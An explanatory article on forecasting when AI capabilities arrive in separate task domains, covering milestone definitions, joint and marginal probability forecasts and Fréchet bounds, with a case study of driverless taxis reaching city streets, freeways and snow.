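# Forecasting when AI capabilities arrive in different task domains

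## What does it mean to forecast AI capabilities domain by domain?

A forecast of AI capabilities by domain gives a separate arrival date for each kind of task, while the more usual forecast gives one date for AI as a whole. Even within driving, the date when cars can drive themselves depends on the road and the weather. The robotaxi company Waymo runs driverless cars on city streets in 13 areas of the United States. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), it had opened freeways to them in only five of those areas before it stopped freeway rides everywhere in November 2026. California had just banned the cars from state highways, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the cars could handle rain,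 fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures in October 2025, but the company was still working towards snowier weather.

Engineers use "operational design domain" to mean the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system should work. Forecasters use "domain" more broadly, for any class of tasks or conditions that they treat separately, such as freeway driving, driving in snow or contest mathematics. How finely to divide domains is a matter of judgement. Ordinary rain and bad storms, for example, may need separate forecasts. Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of a bad storm in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

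### The basic terms

A milestone is an event whose date people try to predict, such as a program playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Arrival is the moment when a system first meets a stated standard in a domain. The standard is often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that leading models now outperform experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions.

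The best-known milestone in AI forecasting, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. They range from systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level to systems that can automate nearly all of AI research. Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover a narrower idea, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

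Nobody knows these dates, so a careful forecast is a probability distribution that divides 100% of the probability among the possible years and "never". The cumulative probability for a year is the total up to and including that year, and the median is the date at which it reaches 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median for HLMI was 2047, as Sarma and colleagues report, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Such a forecast is a single-date forecast, even when it comes with a range of years, because it concerns one overall milestone. It is also sensitive to wording. In the same 2023 survey, the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

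Most such numbers come from AI experts or superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, but may know little about AI. A 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023).

### From one date to a list of dates

Surveys of AI researchers have asked for separate dates for different tasks almost since the surveys began. In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median forecasts. They were 2019 for playing poker at the World Series level, 2026 for writing a song good enough for the US Top 40, and 2046 for writing a *New York Times* best-selling novel. A single date for all these tasks would hide the 27-year spread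 between them.

In symbols, let T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ stand for the unknown arrival times in n domains. The marginal forecast for domain i is the distribution of Tᵢ taken alone, and its cumulative form is

Fᵢ(t) = P(Tᵢ ≤ t),

the probability that arrival in domain i has happened by date t. The curve can only rise. If the forecaster thinks arrival may never come, it levels off below 100%, and if it levels off below 50% there is no median date to quote.

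The researchers' medians are points on n separate curves. A joint forecast contains more, because it assigns a probability to combinations of dates:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(T₁ ≤ t₁ and … and Tₙ ≤ tₙ).

A forecaster can derive every marginal forecast from the joint forecast, but not the reverse, because the marginals omit dependence, the extent to which early arrival in one domain makes early arrival in another more likely. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives freeway driving a 50% chance of arriving in some city by 2030, and gives driving in snow the same chance. Those two figures are compatible with all of the following.

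| Dependence between the two arrivals | Both by 2030 | Only one by 2030 | Neither by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Strong | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Complete | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A company that wants to run driverless shuttles up a freeway to a ski resort needs both freeway driving and snow driving. Its chances double between the top row and the bottom one, though the marginal forecasts are the same in both. Dependence also determines how much the arrival of one capability should change the forecast for the other. With strong dependence, the chance of snow driving by 2030 would rise from 50% to 80% (40 out of 50) if freeway driving arrived by then, and fall to 20% if it didn't. With no dependence, it would stay at 50% either way. The joint forecast is also needed to estimate which capability will probably arrive first and how long the other will take to follow.

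Accounting for dependence between domains takes effort. Ten domains have 45 pairs, and a forecaster has to consider each pair or find a model that represents all of them.

A list also has to allow for domains that behave differently from the average. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply when users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Where they occur, a smooth trend in overall performance is not a reliable way to predict when any one skill will arrive.

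### Three meanings of arrival

People use "arrival" in at least three senses, so a forecast needs to specify which one it means. It can mean a demonstration, in which a system does the task at least once, perhaps under conditions its developers chose. It can mean reliable performance, in which a system achieves a stated success rate across the full range of tasks ordinarily found in the domain. It can also mean public deployment, in which people outside the developer can use the system.

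Driverless travel in Denver shows how one domain can have several arrival dates. In early July 2026 Waymo expected to start driving there without a human driver within weeks, ten months after its launch in the city, as Metzger reported in *No-mo drivers* (2026). By 7 August the driverless cars were on the road, but only employees could ride in them, according to Krystal 93's *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver* (2026). Public rides began on 1 September, at first only for selected users of the company's app, as Prentzel reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026). Forecasters who had predicted August and those who had predicted September could both claim to be right. Neither date establishes when the cars became reliable. To determine that, someone would have to choose a tolerable failure rate and observe enough driving to measure it, and the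 resulting date could be before or after 1 September.

Freeway driving suggests that the three dates don't always come in the order demonstration, reliability, deployment. Waymo was already selling freeway rides when it paused them in May 2026 because several cars had driven into stretches closed for construction. It began to restore them in July, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Deployment therefore came before reliability, by any standard of reliability that includes construction zones. A forecast of first deployment comes true on the day service opens, even if the service is later withdrawn, so a forecaster who means lasting service has to say so in the question.

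Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AGI but extend it to later effects. They separate when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. There is no standard lag between these stages. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

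### Where the proposal came from

The argument for separate dates grew out of dissatisfaction with the overall milestones. Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of several surveys of AI researchers, made it in a post on how to operationalise timelines, the field's word for estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. He criticises each of the usual target events. He argues that AGI is vague and stresses generality, when people care about how capable the systems are. He finds HLMI clearer but too late, because the events that most need attention will come before machines do every task better and more cheaply than people.

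Stein-Perlman's sharpest criticism concerns transformative AI, which researchers define as AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Suppose the AI of 2025 would need ten years to cause such a change and the AI of 2026 would need only one. The 2026 AI would cause the change first and so count as transformative, even though the 2025 AI was also capable of causing it. Whether a system counts as transformative therefore depends on what else is happening in the world as well as on what the system can do.

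Stein-Perlman quotes two other researchers. Michael Aird suggested that, for at least some interventions, it may be more useful to know when various capability levels short of transformative AI will arrive, "in what order, or how far apart from each other", than to know when transformative AI itself will. Ashwin Acharya urged people to think about the details of the different capabilities that will emerge and how those details affect "the actions we can profitably take". A joint forecast gives the timing, order and spacing that Aird describes. Stein-Perlman offered these ideas tentatively and admitted to having no answers.

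Aird and Acharya did not say in the quoted remarks which interventions they had in mind. Aird had written an unpublished draft in January 2022 on how timelines should affect decisions. *Consequences of AI timelines*, a short reference entry that lists the draft, gives the example that a person's timelines determine how heavily to discount work whose benefits are delayed. A single date would give every five-year project the same discount, but if dates differ by domain, a five-year project to prepare for one capability may be far too late while an equally long project aimed at another has time to spare.

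*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, develops the idea much more fully by comparing three imagined paths. In the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Decision-making institutions would still look much as they do now when that happened, and the priority would be to prepare for automating safety research. In the second, AI agents first drive growth across the economy, so different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives, and legal frameworks for AI agents become urgent. In the third, AI first improves how people find information and coordinate. Plans that need ambitious cooperation would become more realistic, and plans that rely on today's ways of making collective decisions would lose value. Forethought concludes that understanding which changes come early would guide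 action at least as well as understanding timelines does. The paths are illustrations with no probabilities attached. They show that the order would matter if people knew it, but Forethought says that forecasting it is hard.

Sarma and colleagues add that different decisions should wait for different kinds of arrival. A dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely available, so security measures should respond once it exists. Labour and education policy can wait for visible economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

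### Choosing better milestones

The usefulness of a list of forecast dates depends on the milestones chosen. Stein-Perlman wanted a milestone to track something people care about, to be easy to forecast, to be simple or concrete, and perhaps to depend only on the properties of the AI. Deployment fits the last criterion poorly because it also depends on decisions by regulators and companies, as it did with freeways in California.

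Milestones that are easy to check tend to be proxies for broader abilities, and a system can reach the milestone without having the ability. People once treated chess as a test of reasoning, but search programs mastered it without reasoning about anything else. A model can pass the bar exam and still lack skills that a practising lawyer needs. A fluke can also satisfy a loosely worded milestone, such as the first published book of fiction by a machine. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* met that one in 1984. It was 120 pages of near-nonsense from a program called Racter, and it found readers only because a computer had written it.

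Several proposals try to avoid these traps by using a scale instead of a single threshold. Richard Ngo suggested the term "t-AGI" for a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do them, so one-minute AGI comes well before one-month AGI. Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, objects that task length may not be the key variable and that the levels are hard to picture. Greenblatt prefers to grade systems by how much they speed up AI research.

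Real work can also provide a scale for measuring AI capabilities. For example, an AI could attempt a random sample of open requests for fixes in public software projects, and its score would be the share of its fixes that the maintainers accept. This measure is concrete and has practical value, but it gets harder as AI improves, because the requests that systems can handle disappear from the pool. Freezing the sample would keep the difficulty constant, but the answers could leak into the training data of later models. For physical tasks, a milestone might require a robot to do the laundry and cook a meal in several houses it has never seen, so that reaching it takes some reliability.

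Some people would still keep the vaguer milestones. In the discussion of Toby Ord's *broad timelines* (2026), one participant complained that nobody can say what makes half the population "permanently unemployable" rather than just unemployed, and predicted that such milestones would become less useful as they got closer. Another agreed that the milestones were vague and might not arrive together, but knew of no crisp, verifiable event that could replace them for estimating the date by which a person's work on AI must have had its effect.

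## What does a single arrival date leave out?

A single arrival date for AI as a whole summarises many arrival dates, and there are several ways to choose it. Suppose driverless taxis open to the public on a city's downtown streets in 2028, in its suburbs in 2029, on its freeways in 2031 and on snow-covered roads in 2040. Two people could agree on all four dates and still disagree about when driverless cars arrived in the city, because one uses the first date and the other uses the last.

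### Four ways to summarise

When the arrival times are sorted from earliest to latest as T₍₁₎, T₍₂₎, …, T₍ₙ₎, statisticians call T₍ₖ₎ the k-th order statistic. A milestone can be defined as any one of these dates. It can also be defined by giving each domain a weight, so that the milestone is reached when the domains that have arrived make up a certain share of the total weight.

| Kind of milestone | Formula | Date in the example |
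|---|---|---|
| First arrival | T₍₁₎ = min(T₁, …, Tₙ) | 2028 |
| k-th arrival | T₍ₖ₎ | 2031 for k = 3 |
| Last arrival | T₍ₙ₎ = max(T₁, …, Tₙ) | 2040 |
| Weighted share | earliest t at which Σ wᵢ·1[Tᵢ ≤ t] ≥ q | 2031 or 2040 for q = 90% |

In the bottom row, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the term 1[Tᵢ ≤ t] equals 1 if domain i has arrived by t and 0 otherwise, and q is the required share. The date depends on the weights. If they follow the miles people drive, with 50% downtown, 20% in the suburbs, 25% on freeways and 5% on snow, the share reaches 95% when freeways open in 2031. With equal weights, the share is only 75% in 2031 and doesn't pass 90% until 2040.

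### The summaries behind familiar milestones

HLMI is a last-arrival milestone because machines have to do every task. So is the "general AI" question on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the rules, which require "a single unified software system" to meet every condition on a list. The conditions include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assembling a detailed model car from instructions, and averaging at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields. One demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car. A program that met every other condition would still not count until it could control a robot well enough to build the car.

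Requiring a single system to pass every test can delay the date further. If one system passes the Turing test and a different one builds the car, both capabilities have arrived, but neither system satisfies the rules. In 2026 the median forecast for this question was November 2030, compared with September 2027 for a "weakly general" system.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of adults who have finished secondary school. It describes one profile in which a system scores above the human median in all ten faculties and another in which it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. Both are last-arrival milestones, since a system reaches them only when its weakest faculty meets the standard. The paper includes all ten because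 a serious weakness in any of them would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do.

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by a share, "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is, so neither the weights nor q is known. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim about AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it names the tasks, how often each occurs, the scoring rule and the resources available to the system. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI.

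In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score a system from 0% to 100% in ten cognitive domains, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. An average like this can hide a complete failure in one domain. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds imagines a system that scores 90% for processing speed and 0% for long-term memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to its total out of 100, even though it can't retain anything new between sessions.

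Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much depends on the kind of average. The generalised mean of scores s₁, …, sₙ is

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages the result over values of p from −1 to 1. By Fourati's calculations, this lowers GPT-5's score from the ordinary average of 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 would therefore have reached a 50% milestone on the ordinary average but fallen well short of it on Fourati's measure.

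A strict milestone in this family sets a threshold for the lowest domain score, so it is reached only when the last domain passes that threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the Hendrycks definition this way, requiring parity with an educated adult in every domain. The systems of 2025 fail by this standard because of their weak domains.

First-arrival milestones matter most for dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues note that systems that fall short of AGI under any definition could still pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. Several AI companies therefore tie extra safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities instead of to general intelligence. The first of these safeguards will be needed when the earliest of those capabilities arrives, and an AGI forecast doesn't give that date.

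Some milestones combine two kinds of summary. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, asked a panel about a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. In symbols, if Sⱼ(t) is the share of tasks that the system has mastered in occupation j, the date is

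max over j of (earliest t at which Sⱼ(t) ≥ 0.9).

A system can miss a tenth of the tasks in every occupation and still qualify as AGI, but it can't miss a fifth of the tasks in even one occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. A forecaster who held both views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

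### From separate forecasts to an overall forecast

To turn the marginal forecasts into a forecast of an overall date, a forecaster has to assume something about dependence. If the domains are independent, the probability that all of them have arrived by t is the product

P(T₍ₙ₎ ≤ t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₙ(t).

The first arrival has happened unless every domain is still missing, so under independence

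P(T₍₁₎ ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(t)).

Without an assumption about dependence, the marginals only confine the answer to a range. For the last arrival the range is

max(0, F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(T₍ₙ₎ ≤ t) ≤ min(F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t)).

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935 from ideas implicit in George Boole's work of 1854. The upper bound holds because the chance that every domain has arrived can't exceed the chance that the least likely one has. The chance that at least one domain hasn't arrived can't exceed the sum of the chances that each hasn't, which is n minus the sum of the Fᵢ. Subtracting this total from 1 gives the lower bound.

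Suppose a city has no driverless taxis yet. A forecaster thinks the probability that they will be open to the public by 2032 is 0.9 downtown, 0.8 in the suburbs, 0.6 on freeways and 0.3 on snow-covered roads.

| Domains open by 2032 | If independent | If they arrive in step | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 1 |
| At least two | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 1 |
| At least three | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.85 |
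| All four | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |

"In step" means that a harder domain opens only in futures where all the easier ones have opened too. The chance that all four open is then the chance that snow opens, 0.3. At the other extreme, the chance is zero, as it would be if the company could afford to develop freeway driving or snow driving but never both. The forecasts allow this because those two probabilities add up to only 0.9.

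If capabilities arrive in step rather than independently, their arrival dates are closer together, so by a given date it is less likely that at least one has arrived and more likely that all have. The chance that at least three have arrived is nearly the same in both cases, but other patterns of dependence could put it anywhere from 0.30 to 0.85.

*Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) gives formulas for the limits on the probability of "at least k out of n". In the example, the upper limit for at least three of the four domains is 0.85. If three or more open, at least two must be among the suburbs, freeways and snow, since downtown can account for only one. The expected number of arrivals among those three is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, so the chance of two or more can't exceed 1.7/2 = 0.85. In general, a forecaster sets aside the r most likely domains, adds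 up the other probabilities and divides by k − r. The upper limit is the smallest result for any r from 0 to k − 1, or 1 if that result is larger than 1. Salako shows how to construct a joint forecast that reaches this limit, so no tighter one is possible without more information.

Both Fréchet bounds can be reached in any one year, but they differ over a whole timetable. As *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013) explains, the upper bound corresponds to perfect positive dependence, which is possible for any number of domains. The lower bound corresponds to perfect opposition, where one domain is early whenever the other is late. This is possible for two domains, but three can't all be opposed to one another. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) credits Rüschendorf with showing that, for any given set of dates, some joint forecast reaches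 the lower bound. With more than two domains, though, a forecaster can't assume that one joint forecast will reach it for every set of dates at once.

Risk analysts have the same difficulty when they know how likely each failure is but not how the failures are related. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes a method for cases where nobody can defend a particular model of dependence. The analyst divides each marginal distribution into slices, treats the probability of every combination of slices as unknown, and has a computer search for the smallest and largest answers consistent with the marginals. Forecasters could use the same method for more complicated milestones, such as the expert panel's.

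The definitions of two domains sometimes narrow the range of possible values for the chance that both capabilities arrive by a given date. For example, driving on snowy freeways can't arrive before driving on freeways, so the chance of having both by 2032 equals the chance of having driving on snowy freeways by then.

### Agreeing on every domain but not on the date

The range grows quickly with the number of domains. Suppose two forecasters agree that each of ten domains has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year. One thinks the domains are independent and so gives "all arrived" a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The other thinks they will all arrive together and gives it 50%, which is about 500 times higher.

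If the forecaster who assumes independence had divided the same work into twenty domains and given each a 50% chance, the chance that the capabilities had all arrived would have been about one in a million. Anyone who multiplies a long list of probabilities should therefore check whether the items are independent. How strongly AI abilities rise together is an empirical question.

The effect on dates is also large. Suppose that each of ten domains is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2047, so that each has a median at the start of 2037. If they all arrive together, 2037 is the median for the first arrival, the last and everything in between. If they are independent, the medians spread out:

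| Milestone | Median date if independent |
|---|---|
| First of ten domains | 2028 |
| Fifth | 2036 |
| Ninth | 2043 |
| Last | 2045 |

Two people who both assume independence can therefore give dates 17 years apart for "general AI" because one means the first arrival and the other means the last. Even if both mean the last arrival, their dates can differ by more than eight years because they disagree about how the domains' arrival dates depend on each other. Asking them about each domain separately would not reveal either disagreement. Requiring only nine of the ten domains instead of all ten brings the date under independence forward by almost two years.

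Real forecasts rarely differ only in the kind of summary they use. The Metaculus median of 2030 is 20 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050, but the forecasters, standards and task lists also differ, so the kind of summary can't explain the whole gap. The choice of summary also affects which number the public hears. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the date for automating all tasks has received far more publicity than the much later date for automating all occupations.

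### The expected share

One useful summary doesn't depend on dependence at all. The expected share of domains that have arrived by t is

E[S(t)] = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t),

which is the ordinary average of the Fᵢ when the weights are equal. The formula holds because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, whether or not the parts are related. In the driving example the expected number of domains open by 2032 is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.6, or 65% of the four. The probabilities in both the "independent" and the "in step" columns of the table also add up to 2.6, apart from rounding. With the mileage weights used earlier, the expected share is about 78%.

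A forecaster can plot the expected share over time using only marginal forecasts. Splitting a domain in two doesn't change the curve if the parts' weights add up to the original weight and their forecasts average out to the original forecast. The choice of weights does affect the curve. In a city where snow driving deserves a weight of 40% and each of the other domains 20%, the expected share by 2032 would be 58%.

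However, the curve gives only the average number of arrivals. If ten domains each have a 50% chance of having arrived, the expected number is five, whether or not the domains are independent. If they are independent, there is an 89% chance that between three and seven have arrived. If they all arrive together, either none have arrived or all ten have. A planner who prepared for five arrivals would be roughly right if the domains are independent, but off by five if they arrive together.

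For the same reason, the date at which the expected share reaches 90% differs from the median date for a 90% milestone. In the example of arrivals between 2027 and 2047, the expected share reaches 90% at the start of 2045. The median date for the ninth of ten arrivals is 2043 if the domains arrive independently and 2037 if they arrive together.

### Many timetables behind one date

Inferring each domain's date from an overall date is even harder. Suppose a forecaster reports only a 50% chance that all four driving domains will be open by 2040. Each domain must then have at least a 50% chance of being open by that year, since all four can't be open if one is missing. Little else follows about any single domain, so downtown service might be almost certain by 2028 or unlikely before 2039.

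A single date also leaves out the order in which the domains arrive. Four domains can arrive in 24 different orders, and ten can arrive in more than 3.6 million, even without ties. The gaps between arrivals can also vary within each order. If downtown, the suburbs and freeways open by 2031 and only snow takes until 2040, the city will have at least nine years of experience with driverless taxis on most of its roads before the milestone, compared with at most two years if all four open between 2038 and 2040.

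One date can determine the others if a model assumes that all progress runs along a single scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses such a model. It represents AI capability by one number, x(t), and defines the arrival time for a threshold y as the first time that x(t) reaches it:

T(y) = inf{t ≥ 0 : x(t) ≥ y}.

If every domain had its own fixed threshold on this scale, the order of arrival would be certain, from lowest threshold to highest, and only the speed would be in doubt. The model has two thresholds, one for AGI and a higher one for superintelligence. Its baseline, which excludes AI self-improvement, takes four times as long to reach superintelligence as to reach AGI. Counting from 2026, if AGI arrives in 2050, superintelligence arrives in 2122.

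The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Panel members who gave that date could have expected AI to overtake programmers decades before lawyers, or both in the same year, and a single date doesn't show which they expected.

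## In what order did self-driving cars reach city streets, freeways and snow?

In the United States, driverless taxi services opened to the public on suburban streets near Phoenix in 2020, in dense San Francisco traffic in 2022 and on freeways in November 2025. The freeway service has shut down twice since it opened. In September 2026 a service opened in Denver, the first of Waymo's cities with heavy snowfall. No service is known to have carried passengers through snow with nobody at the wheel. The order reflects how hard each kind of driving is, but also what regulators permitted and what companies chose to sell.

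### Levels of automation and their limits

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard that most of the industry uses to classify driving systems. The standard, J3016, has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
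| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road the whole time |
| 3 | Drives within its operational design domain | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within its operational design domain, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo's taxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves within set limits on where and when they operate. The level doesn't measure how hard the driving is, so a shuttle circling a dry car park at walking pace and a taxi crossing San Francisco at rush hour can both be Level 4. A forecast of "Level 4 cars by 2030" is therefore incomplete without the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. Level 5 drops the limits on roads and weather, so it can arrive only after cars can handle the hardest conditions. No company has reached it.

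An operational design domain can shrink as well as grow. In April 2026, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which nearly 3,800 of its cars would operate, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. This temporary change reduced the situations in which a car might meet a flooded road at higher speed while the company worked on a permanent fix.

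In the European Union, a self-driving car's approval can limit the weather it drives in. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs type approval for automated driving systems, in which an authority certifies a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* explains that the regulation's definition of the operational design domain, in Article 2(16), explicitly includes environmental restrictions. Under Annex II, a car that reaches the edge of its domain must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over. Waymo wants to run a service in Munich by late 2027. If its approval excluded snow, the cars would have to stop whenever it snowed, even if their software could cope.

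American federal regulators don't approve designs in advance, but they can require recalls. States may add their own controls. California issues permits that can exclude particular kinds of road, so it differs less from Europe than states with lighter rules do.

### From freeway prototypes to city taxis

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google, and freeways were among the first places where its cars drove themselves. In about 2012, Google lent prototypes to employees for their freeway commutes, on condition that they watched the road. Cameras in the cars showed some of them using their phones or dozing. Google concluded that it couldn't rely on a person to supervise a system that rarely needed help, so it gave up on driver-supervised cars (Level 2 in the SAE standard) and aimed for cars that would need no driver (Level 4).

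That decision changed the order of the domains. A supervised car can start on the freeway, where the driving is repetitive, because a person can handle the exceptions. Without a driver, the car has to handle every exception itself, so Waymo started where mistakes would do the least harm. It launched its fully driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, as Westword recounts. The service area was a group of suburbs with wide streets and dry weather.

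Driverless rides reached San Francisco two years later, where the cars had to handle steep hills, cyclists and double-parked vans. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first to offer them to the public there, free and at night, in February 2022. Waymo followed after it received a state permit for a driverless pilot in November 2022 (Waymo, 2024). It could not charge for these rides until the California Public Utilities Commission granted another permit in August 2023. By then, according to Waymo, it had offered free rides for nearly a year. A question about when driverless taxis "launched" in San Francisco could therefore resolve to any of these three dates.

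In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in late 2024. Driverless service continued in the city because Waymo was still running, so a forecast about Cruise would have come out differently from a forecast about the city.

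### Freeways and highway freight

Public freeway rides began on 12 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* reports that Waymo offered them to selected paying riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, after more than a year of tests with employees and their guests. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human backup.

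Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks, began carrying freight on the highway between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in late April 2025, more than six months before Waymo's freeway launch. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though it maintained that the system didn't need one. Freight companies have a reason to start with highways, since trucks can travel between depots near them and avoid most city streets. The order in which self-driving vehicles reach different roads therefore depends on what the vehicles are for as well as how hard each road is to drive.

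In China, the robotaxi and trucking company Pony.ai received permission to run platoons in which driverless trucks follow a lead truck with a driver, according to Inside China Auto's *Pony.ai Begins Driverless Robotaxi and Truck Platoon Tests on Beijing Highways* (2025). By then, its trucks had carried about 500 containers on the expressway that links Beijing, Tianjin and Tanggu. Because the lead driver handles much of the judgement, these platoons are at most a partial step towards driverless highway freight.

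China may also have had driverless taxis on fast roads before the United States did. In August 2023 the technology company Baidu announced "driverless" rides to Wuhan's airport that used both city streets and highways (Leggett, 2023, *Baidu first in China to offer driverless airport rides*). In February 2024 it added "fully driverless" rides over two bridges across the Yangtze (Carsifu, *Baidu launches China's first 24/7 robotaxi service*). If the 2023 cars carried only passengers, Baidu was more than two years ahead of Waymo.

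A forecast question about driverless cars should specify whether any employee is in the vehicle, because Chinese announcements have also used "driverless" for cars with staff in them. A service that opened in 2025 between Shanghai's Disney resort and Pudong airport had a safety operator in the driver's seat because part of the route was highway (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Driverless robotaxi now connects Disney Resort and Pudong airport*, 2025). Pony.ai's paid expressway rides in Beijing also began with staff at the wheel, in 2024 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Paid Robotaxi Services Available at Beijing Daxing International Airport*, 2024). Tests without them started only in January 2025 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways*, 2025).

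### Has a driverless taxi carried passengers in snow?

Google's self-driving cars drove on snowy public roads near Lake Tahoe in 2012, and Waymo was testing minivans in snow by 2017, as Fortune (2017) reported. In January 2026, nearly 14 years after the Tahoe drives, Waymo's driverless service was still limited to temperate cities, The Minnesota Star Tribune (2026) noted.

Waymo began public rides in Denver, its first snowy city, in September. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served. TNW points out that the company didn't say at launch whether the cars would drive in snow. Waymo has said it designs its cars to stop safely when conditions deteriorate.

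In March 2026, Waymo released footage of its cars in tests on snowy streets in six cities. In Philadelphia, one of the six, the cars still had a driver at the wheel, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026). Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA also used safety drivers when it tested vans on snow and ice in Oslo in 2025, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *MOIA initiates autonomous vehicle tests in Oslo’s winter conditions*.

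Beijing is the most likely place for an exception. Pony.ai had to pass tests that included snow to get a permit there, according to EV Design & Manufacturing. The permit let its cars run without a driver, but they still had to carry a human supervisor, as *Autonomy Becomes Autonomous* explains. A later service in Beijing may have carried someone through light snow without anyone recording it.

"Snow" covers several domains, which is part of the difficulty. Waymo distinguishes a light dusting from a whiteout, and treats covered roads, icy patches and roadside snowbanks as separate problems. Its software is designed to tell snow, slush and ice apart and to adjust speed and braking to the available grip. A service that ran on ploughed streets after a storm would meet some definitions of snow driving but not others.

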